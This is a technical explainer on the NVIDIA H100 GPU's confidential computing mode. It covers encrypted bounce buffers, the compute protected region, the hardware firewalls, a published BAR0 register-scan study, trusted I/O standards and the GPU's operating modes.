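# NVIDIA H100 confidential computing mode and its encrypted bounce buffers

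## Why a GPU cannot simply join a confidential virtual machine

The NVIDIA H100 is a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) used mainly to train and run large AI models. It was the first product of NVIDIA's Hopper architecture and the first commercial GPU with a confidential computing mode, which lets a customer run a program on a rented machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program or its data. The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. It works as an extension of a virtual machine that the central processor (CPU) already shields from the owner. CPU makers built that shield to keep out devices, including GPUs, and much of the H100's design follows from this.

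### Data in use and the confidential virtual machine

Disk encryption protects data at rest, and protocols such as TLS protect data in motion across a network. To compute on data, a program normally has to decrypt it into memory, where it is called data in use. In a public cloud, the provider owns that memory. The customer rents a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others. A program called the hypervisor creates the VMs, divides the hardware among them and, in the ordinary design, can read all of their memory. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an introduction to AMD's technology, attributes this to the way CPUs have always ranked software, with code at a higher privilege level having access to everything below it. A malicious insider can therefore expose a customer's data, but so can a bug in the provider's software or a stray crash dump.

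Under confidential computing, the hypervisor still decides which VMs run and how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer read or change what is in that memory. A VM with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). It is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment whose state can be proved to an outside party. The owner of a CVM does not trust any part of the host, which includes the physical machine's operating system, its hypervisor and its administrators.

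The H100 relies on one of two CPU technologies for its CVM. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, began with encryption alone. An engine in each memory controller encrypts what the CPU writes to the memory chips and decrypts what it reads back, using a random key that is unique to each VM and that no software can read. A hypervisor that reads the VM's memory therefore gets ciphertext. But it could still overwrite a page with junk, or save a page's ciphertext and put it back later so that the VM works on stale data (AMD, 2020). To prevent this, the third version of the technology, SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), adds a reverse map table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records the page's owner and the address at which the owner should find it. The hardware checks the table after it translates an address, and a write from anyone but the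 owner causes a fault. A VM that reads a private page should then get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) put trusted software called the TDX module between the hypervisor and the VM. The module runs in its own CPU mode, and the hypervisor has to call it to create a CVM, give it a page or run it. Encryption engines at the memory controllers again encrypt and decrypt the data. In the specification from Intel (2025), the hypervisor assigns each CVM a key number but cannot access the key itself. The two companies' designs differ most in address translation. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor keeps the page tables and the hardware checks each result against the reverse map table. TDX uses separate tables for shared and private memory. The hypervisor manages the shared table, while the private table is encrypted and only the module can edit it directly.

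### Private pages, shared pages and devices

A completely sealed VM could not receive a network packet, so both technologies let the CVM divide its memory into private pages, which only it can read, and shared pages, which it opens to the host and to devices. The CVM, not the host, sets one bit per page to mark it as private or shared. AMD calls this the C-bit, and Intel calls it the SHARED bit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, all of a TDX guest's memory starts out private, and device drivers are the main users of the pages it later converts to shared. The same document warns that the hypervisor entirely controls the content of a shared page.

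Devices need shared pages because of how they move data. A disk controller, network card or GPU usually connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard high-speed bus for such hardware. The device uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory, so the CPU does not have to copy every byte. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) intercepts each DMA request, translates its address and restricts the device to the memory that the hypervisor has allotted to it.

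The IOMMU is not enough to protect a CVM, because the hypervisor configures it. *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) therefore excludes the IOMMU from the components that a CVM trusts. AMD's 2020 threat model goes further and assumes that every PCI device is malicious and may be working with the hypervisor. According to a later AMD white paper on trusted input and output, SEV-SNP hardware treats a device's memory access as if it came from host software. A device can therefore use only the CVM's shared memory. TDX imposes the same limit. An H100 attached to an ordinary VM can reach any page the IOMMU permits, but one attached to a CVM can reach only those permitted pages that the CVM has also marked as shared.

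Disks and network cards can easily work within this restriction. The CVM encrypts a file or message in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a staging area in shared memory, called a bounce buffer, where the device reads it by DMA. In a TDX guest, Linux sends most DMA traffic through a pool of bounce buffers that it converts to shared memory at boot. This requires an extra copy, but nothing leaks, because a disk can store ciphertext and a network card can forward it without the key.

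### The conflict

A GPU computes on the data it receives, so code and data must be in plaintext in its own memory before it can process them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a reconstruction of NVIDIA's largely undocumented system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, uses this requirement to distinguish GPUs from other devices. The GPU's memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips in the same package as the processor. AMD and Intel encrypt main memory, but the usual reason for not encrypting HBM, given in *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to keep model weights from being stolen, is that the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and decrypting them at each access would slow it too much. The H100 therefore keeps HBM in plaintext and controls who may read it.

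Without further measures, the host can read the data a customer loads onto a GPU. Cloud providers normally give a customer a GPU by passthrough, which assigns the whole physical device to one VM and leaves the driver in that VM to operate it, but the host can still access the device. A GPU presents its control registers and memory to the CPU as ranges of ordinary addresses, a technique called memory-mapped I/O. The base address registers (BARs) define where these ranges lie, and engineers also call the ranges themselves BARs. On the H100, the first range, BAR0, spans 16 megabytes of registers. Gu and colleagues point out that with confidential computing off, an administrator on the host can freely read and change both the registers and the GPU's memory through the BARs, including any customer data there. To protect that data, Hopper GPUs provide a region of GPU memory that the hardware blocks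 the host from accessing.

Data is also exposed on its way to the GPU. PCIe analyzers, which sit between a card and its slot and record all the traffic between them, are common tools for testing new hardware. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

The CVM has no good way to use an unmodified GPU. The host can read any plaintext the CVM puts in a shared page, and the GPU cannot compute on ciphertext, which is what the CVM would write for a disk. Opening private memory to the GPU would not be enough, even if the CPU allowed it, because the data would still cross PCIe in the clear. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's first white paper on the feature, justifies an encrypted session on the same two grounds, that the private pages are closed to the GPU and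 the bus is untrusted. The GPU must therefore hold its own key and decrypt the data on its side of the bus. Because the host chooses which device to attach, the CVM must also check that it is sharing a key with a genuine H100, which it does through attestation, signed proof of the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration.

### AES-GCM in brief

This route uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The cipher takes the key *K*, a plaintext *P* and a 96-bit initialization vector (IV), and returns a ciphertext *C* and a short authentication tag *T*. AES turns the key and the IV into a stream of pseudorandom bits *S*, and the ciphertext is the bitwise exclusive-or of the plaintext and the stream, *C* = *P* ⊕ *S*. The receiver, who holds the same key, generates the same stream and applies it again to recover *P*. It also recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from *T*, so it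 detects a change of even one bit in transit. Anyone with *K* can compute the tag, so it shows that a holder of the key produced the message but not which one, and NVIDIA's white papers are imprecise in calling it a digital signature. The IV need not be secret, but it must never repeat under one key. Two messages with the same IV would share the same stream, so *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂, and an eavesdropper could combine the ciphertexts to learn how the plaintexts differ. The driver and the GPU therefore each keep their own count and advance the IV with every message, which also makes a replayed message fail.

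### Who the attacker is

NVIDIA's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the host. The current edition of its white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), places software attacks, cryptographic attacks, "basic physical attacks", the replay of old data and the rollback of software to an older version in scope. The basic physical attack is an interposer, a probe inserted into the PCIe or main-memory bus. Rollback covers firmware, since an old release with a known vulnerability would still pass a simple signature check if NVIDIA had once signed it. Gu and colleagues add that the host's administrators could try to rewrite the GPU's firmware, reach the card through the server's separate management controller, or detach the GPU and attach it to a different CVM.

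Denial of service is out of scope because the host controls the power supply and the scheduler and can always decline to run a CVM. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs, the host still launches the CVMs and assigns devices to them. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the HBM inside. This exclusion matters more than the first because the HBM holds plaintext. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, so the exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, though perhaps less so for someone whose adversary has a laboratory and can risk destroying several GPUs.

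The H100 also inherits the CPU's security limits. One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to prevent an interposer on the main-memory bus from leaking data or code. AMD's encryption protects against a probe that only listens, but AMD's 2020 paper leaves out of scope an attacker who manipulates the memory bus while the VM is running, and it offers no specific hardware defense against side channels in the CPU's internal structures, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. CPU flaws also put the GPU at risk because the CVM has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the CVM does not need to attack the GPU. Researchers have found a number of such flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and fixing them requires timely firmware and microcode updates.

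### The path of one weight

For example, a program in the CVM may need to send the GPU a weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a language model. The CVM has already read the model from an encrypted disk into private memory. The program requests a copy to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as it would on an ordinary machine. NVIDIA's software inside the CVM encrypts the block of data that contains the weight with AES-GCM, using a key that the driver and the GPU derived at startup from a session under the SPDM standard. It then places the ciphertext and the tag in a bounce buffer in shared memory, where the host can copy, corrupt or delete the block but cannot decrypt it.

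A copy engine, the GPU unit that carries out DMA, fetches the block across PCIe, decrypts it and checks the tag. It writes the weight as plaintext to the compute protected region (CPR), the part of GPU memory that the hardware prevents the host and other GPUs from accessing. The processing cores use the weight there without decrypting it again. The copy engine encrypts results before sending them back, and the CVM decrypts them in private memory.

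NVIDIA opened this system to early users in July 2023. Nertney's white paper, dated July 25, advised developers to run only representative data and code on it until the general release. The paper's edition for that release is dated February 23, 2024. In its announcement, NVIDIA tied general availability to CUDA 12.4 and limited it to one GPU passed through to one CVM, on AMD's Milan and Genoa processors or Intel's Emerald Rapids. Cloud providers adopted it slowly. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of CPU and GPU protections, still found confidential H100s in production only at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

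## Why NVIDIA routed traffic through encrypted shared memory

The H100's protected memory was developed from a feature for playing films. Film studios do not want the viewer's computer to copy the video that the GPU decodes, so NVIDIA's GPUs hold the decrypted frames in a closed area of GPU memory called the video protected region (VPR). An engine that reads from this region triggers a fault if it then tries to write anywhere else. Only a secured display engine is exempt, because it has to send the frames to a screen over HDMI or DisplayPort.

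When confidential computing emerged, a few NVIDIA engineers asked whether this rule, or a similar one, could protect a cloud customer's computation. The customer's data would replace the film, and an engine that encrypts everything it sends out would replace the display engine.

### Ampere Protected Memory

The engineers first tried the idea on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Ampere hardware could support a partial version. With new firmware, an Ampere GPU could set aside an enclave in its memory. Only SEC2, a security microcontroller on the GPU, could read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted everything it wrote outside. Any other engine that tried to do this faulted. NVIDIA called the feature Ampere Protected Memory (APM) to avoid confusion with full confidential computing. The company built a proof of concept, which Microsoft offered in a private preview on Azure,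 its cloud platform, and the two companies asked users for feedback.

APM kept data confidential, but by the engineers' own assessment it did not keep code confidential or protect the integrity of code or data. This is probably because the film rule governs only where data may go after an engine has read it. The rule holds whatever program the GPU runs, so even a program altered by an attacker cannot write plaintext outside the enclave, but it can still compute wrong answers. A studio can accept this weakness because a pirate gains nothing by corrupting a film, but a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on a rented GPU needs correct answers.

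To close these gaps, the team needed new hardware, which it requested late in the H100's development. The other hardware teams still managed to fit it in. The H100 gained firewalls that keep the host and other GPUs out of the protected memory, and encryption circuits in its copy engines. It also kept a version of the film rule, under which an engine in confidential mode can write outside the protected memory only if the hardware forces it to encrypt the data.

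NVIDIA moved the encryption of outgoing bulk data from SEC2 to the copy engines. Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 on the H100 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, though they could not establish why. The copy engines were an obvious choice because they already carried the large transfers.

### Graviton and HIX

Academic researchers had proposed confidential GPUs several years earlier. Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and colleagues, changed the GPU's command processor, which reads launch instructions and sets up the processing cores to carry them out. HIX, a 2019 design by Jang and colleagues, instead changed the I/O interconnect between the CPU and GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. They also say that HIX did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

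Other groups tried to avoid hardware changes. SAGE (2023) used a protected enclave on the CPU to verify the GPU, and Honeycomb (2023) analyzed GPU programs as they were loaded. Gu and colleagues identify the fixed hardware of commercial GPUs as one of the greatest obstacles to all this work. NVIDIA could change its own chips and firmware, so it did not face this obstacle. The H100 places much of the enforcement inside the GPU, as Graviton did. Unlike HIX, it also treats the bus as hostile and encrypts the data that crosses it.

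### What "software-mediated" means

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways to bring a GPU into a CVM's trusted environment. The H100 uses one of them, bounce buffers. The other, often called trusted I/O, lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link.

In the bounce-buffer method, which engineers often call software-mediated, only the CPU side encrypts and decrypts data in software. Inside the CVM, NVIDIA's software runs AES-GCM on the ordinary processor cores. Gu and colleagues observed this by substituting their own version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and recording the calls that CUDA made to it. On the GPU side, dedicated circuits in the copy engine encrypt and decrypt the data during the transfer. The CPU is therefore the bottleneck, and NVIDIA put the resulting limit at roughly 4 gigabytes per second in its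 2023 announcement of the early-access release.

Software also decides what to encrypt. Besides user data, a GPU driver exchanges commands, completion signals, error reports and other information with the device, and NVIDIA had to find and protect each kind. Gu and colleagues consider this a limitation of the design because it complicates development and raises the risk that some data will cross the bus unprotected. Link encryption covers the traffic on a protected connection, so the driver does not have to handle each structure separately.

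### How trusted I/O admits a device

Trusted I/O combines several standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCIe standard, encrypts a link and detects changes to its traffic. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device enters and leaves a CVM's trusted environment. Both rely on SPDM, which the H100 also uses, to authenticate the device and set up a secure session.

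On the CPU side, a component called the TEE Security Manager (TSM) runs the process and communicates with a counterpart in the device, the Device Security Manager. On AMD systems the TSM is firmware in a coprocessor. On Intel systems it is the TDX module. Setting up a device takes four main steps:

1. The TSM authenticates the device and opens a secure session with it.
2. The TSM installs IDE keys at both ends of the PCIe link, and the hardware begins to encrypt traffic.
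3. The host asks the TSM to bind the device to a particular CVM. The device enters TDISP's LOCKED state and waits for the CVM to check it.
4. The CVM requests a report on the device through the TSM. If it accepts the result, it has the device moved to the RUN state, in which the device can access private memory by DMA.

The host carries many of the messages in this process, but the CVM does not have to trust it, and the host must not choose the keys itself. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), the request to merge the first Linux support, explains that the CVM will later ask the TSM to certify the device. Keys from the host would be useless for this purpose because the host is outside the CVM's trust boundary. There is also a practical obstacle, since only one of the CPU architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port,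 the CPU's end of the PCIe connection.

The IOMMU, which the hypervisor normally configures, also needs new protection. In TDX Connect, Intel's version of trusted I/O, the TDX module controls the translation of device requests to private memory, and the T-bit marks trusted PCIe packets. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, adds a Secure Device Table, in which the IOMMU tracks each device's security attributes.

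The two methods therefore place very different demands on the rest of the machine:

| Component | Bounce buffers | Trusted I/O |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | SEV-SNP or TDX, plus core time for encryption | SEV-TIO or TDX Connect, with IDE in the root port and an IOMMU that recognizes trusted devices |
| GPU | Protected memory, an SPDM session and AES-GCM in the copy engines | Protected memory, IDE in the PCIe interface and a Device Security Manager that supports TDISP |
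| PCIe switch | No new feature, since ciphertext travels as ordinary data | IDE flow-through, which passes encrypted packets along |
| Host operating system | Support for CVMs and GPU passthrough | The same, plus software to set up link encryption and bind devices through the TSM |
| CVM operating system | An NVIDIA driver that encrypts and decrypts | Support for checking a device, accepting it and giving it private memory |

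NVIDIA does almost all the new work for bounce buffers, in its GPU and driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that NVIDIA's software needs no special hooks in the hypervisor. Trusted I/O, by contrast, works only if the CPU maker, the GPU maker, the operating system developers and, in servers with a PCIe switch, the switch maker all support it.

### Support in 2023 and since

When NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode to early users in July 2023, even ordinary CVMs were difficult to run. NVIDIA listed AMD's Milan and Genoa processors as suitable. Intel's Sapphire Rapids had TDX, but Intel enabled it only for selected customers. NVIDIA's example system used a special build of Linux 5.19-rc6, a prerelease kernel, on both the host and the CVM. The requirements listed SEV-SNP or TDX but not link encryption.

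Trusted I/O was then at the specification stage. The TDX Connect and SEV-TIO documents that Gu and colleagues cite both date from 2023. Intel later included TDX Connect in its Xeon 6 processors, but warned on a page about its confidential computing products that the host operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025.

Mainline Linux first supported the link-encryption step in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Three vendors had written implementations, but Williams submitted only the one for AMD's SEV-TIO and expected the others to follow in the next version. The code could authenticate a device and encrypt its link, which may already stop an interposer from capturing plaintext on PCIe. It could not yet give a CVM a device with access to private memory, because Linux 6.19 contained only the basic framework for that.

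Work on the remaining steps continued through 2026. In February, Kardashevskiy asked other developers to comment on *PCI/TSM*, a patch series that would let an AMD CVM lock and accept a device. In March, Williams outlined on a mailing list the first round of TDX Connect support, which again left IOMMU coordination and device assignment for later.

The kernel's history suggests slow progress after that. *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (Williams, 2025) contains the commit notes for the central file for this work, as it stood in the summer of 2026. The file had last changed in November 2025, before the release of 6.19, and the operations for the CVM's side were still placeholders. This indicates that mainline Linux had not completed the whole route. A working system may still have existed, since developers may have added code elsewhere in the kernel and vendors can ship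 modified versions.

In August 2025, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described trusted I/O as an alternative to the bounce buffer on Blackwell when paired with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but elsewhere placed it in the future. The release notes that NVIDIA (2025) published that month for driver 580 list the single-GPU modes on both Hopper and Blackwell as using a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report, from the release notes for driver 590, that this was still the only method on either generation.

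The H100 is unlikely to stop needing encrypted bounce buffers. NVIDIA's plans for trusted I/O include Blackwell but not Hopper, and IDE requires encryption hardware in the device's PCIe interface, which a driver update cannot add.

Intel, at least, remains committed to the approach. In October 2026 it announced that it would end support for SGX, its older technology for protecting part of an application, after the upcoming Diamond Rapids processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists trusted I/O among the TDX additions that accompany the change.

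### Stated and inferred reasons

The one direct reason NVIDIA has given for the bounce buffer is that the CPU blocks the GPU from accessing private memory. That was sufficient reason on the CPUs of 2023, but it does not explain why NVIDIA released the H100's confidential mode with a bounce buffer instead of waiting for trusted I/O. NVIDIA does not address that choice in any of the papers and announcements discussed here.

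NVIDIA cannot have chosen bounce buffers for their speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that encrypting data on the link itself, which they call inline encryption, performs better because it removes the shared area and the copying into and out of it. NVIDIA wanted existing CUDA programs to run without changes. Bounce buffers largely meet this goal because the driver hides the encryption from the application, but trusted I/O would meet it too.

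Timing is the most likely explanation. If NVIDIA had waited for mainline Linux to support even link encryption (IDE), the feature would have reached its first users about two and a half years later. The late hardware request also supports this explanation. NVIDIA had already tried a design on Ampere in which an engine encrypts data as it leaves protected memory. A team with little time left could more easily extend that design than build a new PCIe interface around protocols that no available CPU platform could yet use. The engineers confirm that the request came late, but they do not say that this ruled out IDE.

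NVIDIA may also have chosen shared memory for portability. SEV-SNP and TDX both let a CVM share selected pages, so the same basic method works on AMD and Intel machines. Trusted I/O requires separate TSM support for each CPU architecture, which is one reason the Linux work arrived in stages.

Bounce buffers also have a security advantage, although NVIDIA does not present it as a reason for choosing them. A GPU that can access only shared pages can read what the CVM sends it but not the rest of the CVM's memory, even if an attacker controls the GPU's firmware. A trusted I/O device in the RUN state can also access private memory, so TDX Connect requires the CVM to include the device in its trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the CVM's security. The added machinery can also have flaws. Intel's December 2025 security advisory describes vulnerabilities on Xeon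 6 processors with TDX Connect, rated low severity by Intel, that might disclose information or allow an attacker to gain privileges.

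## The compute protected region and the firewalls around it

In confidential mode, most of the H100's memory becomes the compute protected region (CPR). A small remainder stays open to the host and other GPUs so that the H100 can still exchange data with them. Hardware firewalls block outside access to the CPR, and a separate set of rules stops the GPU's own engines from moving plaintext out of it.

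NVIDIA has published little about the circuits that enforce this. When a user asked on its developer forum how the copy engine and SEC2 work, the reply in the thread *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names for hardware the company does not document further. The most detailed public account is NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023). It describes ways such a GPU could work, and the H100 may not follow all of them, so its details are most credible where tests or released software agree.

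### Protected and unprotected memory

In the patent application, the GPU marks all of its memory as protected when it boots in confidential mode. The driver in the CVM then decides whether it needs any unprotected memory and, if so, sets aside one contiguous block. The example split is 95% protected and 5% unprotected, which would leave 4 gigabytes unprotected on an 80-gigabyte H100, but NVIDIA does not say that the H100 uses this ratio. The CVM's user can resize the block after boot, but only before any program has allocated GPU memory, because scattered allocations might leave no contiguous space for the new size.

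NVIDIA's released software broadly fits this description. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_conf_compute_mem_size_info* documents a management library call that returns the sizes of the protected and unprotected memory. NVIDIA's *Device Commands* lists another call that sets the size of the unprotected part in kibibytes.

The CPR holds everything the customer wants to hide, including model weights, input data, results and CUDA kernels (the programs that run on the GPU's cores). Gu and colleagues found that the buffer where the hardware logs memory faults also moves into the CPR, as do many of the queues from which the engines take commands. A host that could rewrite those queues might make the GPU do something the customer didn't ask for.

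The unprotected block has fewer uses. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, lists encrypted command buffers and encrypted bounce buffers for transfers between GPUs. Both must be encrypted because nothing restricts outside access to this memory. A CVM with only one GPU does not need the buffers for transfers between GPUs. Gu and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's drivers leaves its encrypted commands in the CVM's shared memory rather than on the GPU, so a single-GPU system may make little use of the block.

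NVIDIA's patent application describes another closed area, the access controlled region, for the firmware and microcontrollers that maintain the protections. Neither the host nor the customer's kernels can read this region.

Data in the CPR stays in plaintext so that the GPU can process it at full speed. NVIDIA accepts the risk because an ordinary interposer cannot reach memory inside the GPU's package.

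### The PCIe firewall

The PCIe firewall blocks the host from all of the CPR and from most of the GPU's control registers. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU can reach GPU memory by several routes, and the firewall has to block all of them. The patent application lists two address ranges, BAR1 and BAR2, and an interface called PRAMIN. In the design it describes, the GPU's memory management unit (MMU), which translates addresses, also checks requests. The MMU can use a hardware identifier to determine where a request came from, and it returns a fault if the sender isn't allowed to access the region.

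The firewall also removes the customer's own driver's BAR2 access to the CPR, because the driver runs on the CPU and reaches the GPU over the same bus as the host. Gu and colleagues found that the driver instead sends requests to the GPU System Processor (GSP), the microcontroller that manages the GPU, to copy data into or out of the region. The data is encrypted while it crosses the bus.

GPU firmware sets up the firewall during a reset, after it wipes the memory and before it enables PCIe. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the BARs stay completely blocked until the wipe is finished. The host therefore cannot read the last customer's leftover data or access the CPR before the firewall is up.

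The host selects the GPU's mode, so it could still try to leave the firewall off by disabling confidential computing. Nertney confirms that none of the firewalls is active in that case. The customer can detect this through attestation, because the GPU's signed measurements cover the mode and the boot-time settings of the PCIe firewall.

A server can also reach the GPU without going through PCIe. Its management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, communicates with the card over its own slow bus. Nertney states that the H100 closes any such path that could reach customer data and exposes only basic information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard hardware debugging port.

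### The NVLink firewall

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct high-speed connection between GPUs, normally lets a kernel on one GPU read another GPU's memory without involving the CPU. This would be a serious vulnerability in a confidential system, because the host can assign neighboring GPUs to different customers or run one of them outside confidential mode. The NVLink firewall therefore blocks every other GPU from the CPR, including GPUs that belong to the same CVM.

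Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described a way for two GPUs in one CVM to exchange data despite the firewall:

1. The driver gives the copy engines of both GPUs a shared key.
2. The copy engine on the sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it over NVLink into the unprotected memory of the receiving GPU.
3. The copy engine on the receiving GPU decrypts the data into its own CPR.

The patent application includes a variant in which the sender leaves the ciphertext in its own unprotected memory and the receiver fetches it. In both versions the firewall stays closed and the unprotected block serves as a bounce buffer.

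Hopper's software did not follow this plan. The first releases allowed only one GPU per CVM. The later eight-GPU mode, protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, a choice Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. Nertney and Mandakolathur list encrypted NVLink as a feature of Blackwell.

### The BAR0 decoupler and the register scan

Control registers need different treatment from memory because the host must keep access to a few of them, for instance to reset the GPU. Others could let the host weaken the protections or observe the customer's work, so NVIDIA added a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler, which limits the host's access to the registers. NVIDIA says its rule is to protect any register that could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of the customer's data.

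Gu and colleagues tested how much the decoupler hides with a program that imitates an attacker probing all of BAR0 on an H100. Starting at offset zero, the program read all 16 megabytes in 4-byte steps, for a total of 4,194,304 reads. They ran it with confidential computing off and then on, and sorted the results into nonzero values, zeros and error codes, which the GPU returns as hexadecimal numbers that begin with "bad".

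| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The decoupler clearly works on a large scale, since about 333,000 fields returned a value with the mode off, roughly 320 times as many as with it on. But the 99.78% figure overstates the change, because most of those addresses returned only errors with the mode off. The zeros that replace the errors still help the defense because, as Gu and colleagues point out, an attacker who reads zero cannot easily tell a protected register from an address with no register behind it.

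It is much harder to say whether the remaining 1,042 fields are safe. NVIDIA does not publicly document its registers, and its open-source driver and tools mention only a few. Gu and colleagues identified one value that the host can still read through BAR0, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU reports a memory fault. They consider the risk low because faults are rare. They could not assess most of the other fields and called on NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

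The count of 1,042 is also a minimum, because a host-readable register that held zero during the scan looks the same as a hidden one. About 8,000 addresses still returned error codes, and it is unclear why the decoupler does not turn these into zeros as well. The program only read registers, so it could not show which ones accept writes, and a hostile write could do more damage than a read. The scan also did not test the barrier around the CPR itself, since it covered the register range and not the BARs that map GPU memory.

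### What the GPU's own engines may do

The H100 restricts its own engines as well as outside access, because the host can read any plaintext the GPU writes to its unprotected block or the CVM's shared pages. Without this restriction, a kernel with a faulty pointer could expose data by accident, and the patent application gives software bugs as a reason for such restrictions. If a compute engine working in the CPR tries to write outside it, the MMU blocks the access and raises a fault.

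Gu and colleagues describe this rule as a restriction that begins when a compute engine first accesses the CPR, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud simply say that compute engines cannot go outside the region. The difference probably matters little in practice, since a confidential kernel has its code and data in the CPR from the start.

The sources also differ on reads. Parts of the patent application mention only a ban on writing outside the CPR, as in the old rule for films. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that the H100 also blocks reading outside it, and Gu and colleagues agree. Blocking reads prevents a kernel from taking its input from memory that the host can alter, which a ban on writes alone would allow.

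Some engines have to cross the boundary so that data can enter and leave. The copy engines are the main exception, and they may cross only with encryption. The GSP and SEC2, which belong to the GPU's trusted base, also exchange data with the CVM through shared memory. The GSP encrypts the customer data it sends. SEC2 is a partial exception to the rule that hardware encrypts everything on its way out. It cannot encrypt, so the signals it uses to report a finished task are unprotected in shared memory, as Gu and colleagues found. These signals contain no customer data, but the host can read or change them.

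### The copy engine's four cases

A copy engine's behavior depends on the data's source and destination. Memory outside the CPR includes the unprotected block on the GPU and the CVM's shared pages.

| From | To | What the copy engine does |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | Outside | Encrypts the data and writes out an authentication tag |
| Outside | CPR | Decrypts the data and checks its tag |
| CPR | CPR | Copies plaintext |
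| Outside | Outside | Copies the data unchanged |

In the patent application, hardware logic enforces the first two cases, so a program cannot request a plaintext copy out of the CPR, either by accident or deliberately. The other two cases need no encryption because a copy within the CPR never leaves protected memory, and a copy between two unprotected places moves only data that the host could already read.

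The engine calculates the tag for incoming data over the whole transfer, so it cannot verify the data until it has processed the last piece. According to the patent application, the engine may not have room to hold a large transfer until then, so it writes the decrypted data into the CPR as it goes. If the tag turns out to be wrong, the bad data is already in the CPR, and the engine does not erase it. The drivers in the CVM have to make sure that no program uses the data and that it gets wiped.

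AES-GCM encrypts bit by bit, so a host that flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The host could alter a chosen part of a model's weights and leave the rest intact. If the H100 works as the application describes, its hardware detects such a change, but the driver must prevent the altered weights from being used. The customer already has to trust the driver, which holds the keys, but a driver bug that let a kernel start before the check finished would defeat the integrity protection for that transfer.

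## The operating modes, from CC-off to protected PCIe

The H100's firewalls, register decoupler and encrypting copy engines stay inactive until the GPU enters a protected mode. NVIDIA's 2023 design had three modes, CC-off, CC-on and CC-devtools. In 2025 NVIDIA made a fourth mode, protected PCIe (PPCIe), generally available. It assigns eight GPUs to one CVM but leaves the traffic between the GPUs in plaintext. The host sets the mode, even though the CVM does not trust the host.

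### CC-off, CC-on and CC-devtools

In CC-off, the H100 works as an ordinary GPU, with no encryption or firewalls. CC-on activates every protection and blocks the routes operators and engineers normally use to inspect a card. Nertney describes three of these routes: the performance counters, the server's management controller and the JTAG debugging port.

NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in CC-on because, according to Nertney, they could reveal how the GPU is behaving. These circuits count events such as memory accesses while a program runs, and profilers read them to find out why a kernel is slow. The counts vary with the program and its input, so they carry information about both. A host that sampled them while a language model answered customers might tell long prompts from short ones without decrypting anything. Nertney gives no example of such an attack.

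The management controller can normally query the counters too, so blocking them only on the PCIe bus would not be enough. CC-on therefore limits the controller to basic health information. JTAG would be even more dangerous, because it gives engineers access to a chip's internal state, behind the firewalls and the encryption.

CC-devtools mode is for profiling and debugging. It keeps the encryption and bounce buffers of CC-on but reopens the counters and data paths that developer tools need. Profiling in CC-off would omit the overhead of encrypted transfers, which developers often need to measure before moving a program to a confidential GPU.

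Neither edition of NVIDIA's white paper names the tools that work in devtools mode. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) gives Nsight Systems, a profiler that records a timeline of CPU and GPU activity, as an example of a tool that the firewalls block in confidential mode. Devtools mode therefore presumably allows the Nsight profilers. JTAG probably stays blocked, since it serves chip engineers and CUDA profilers do not depend on it.

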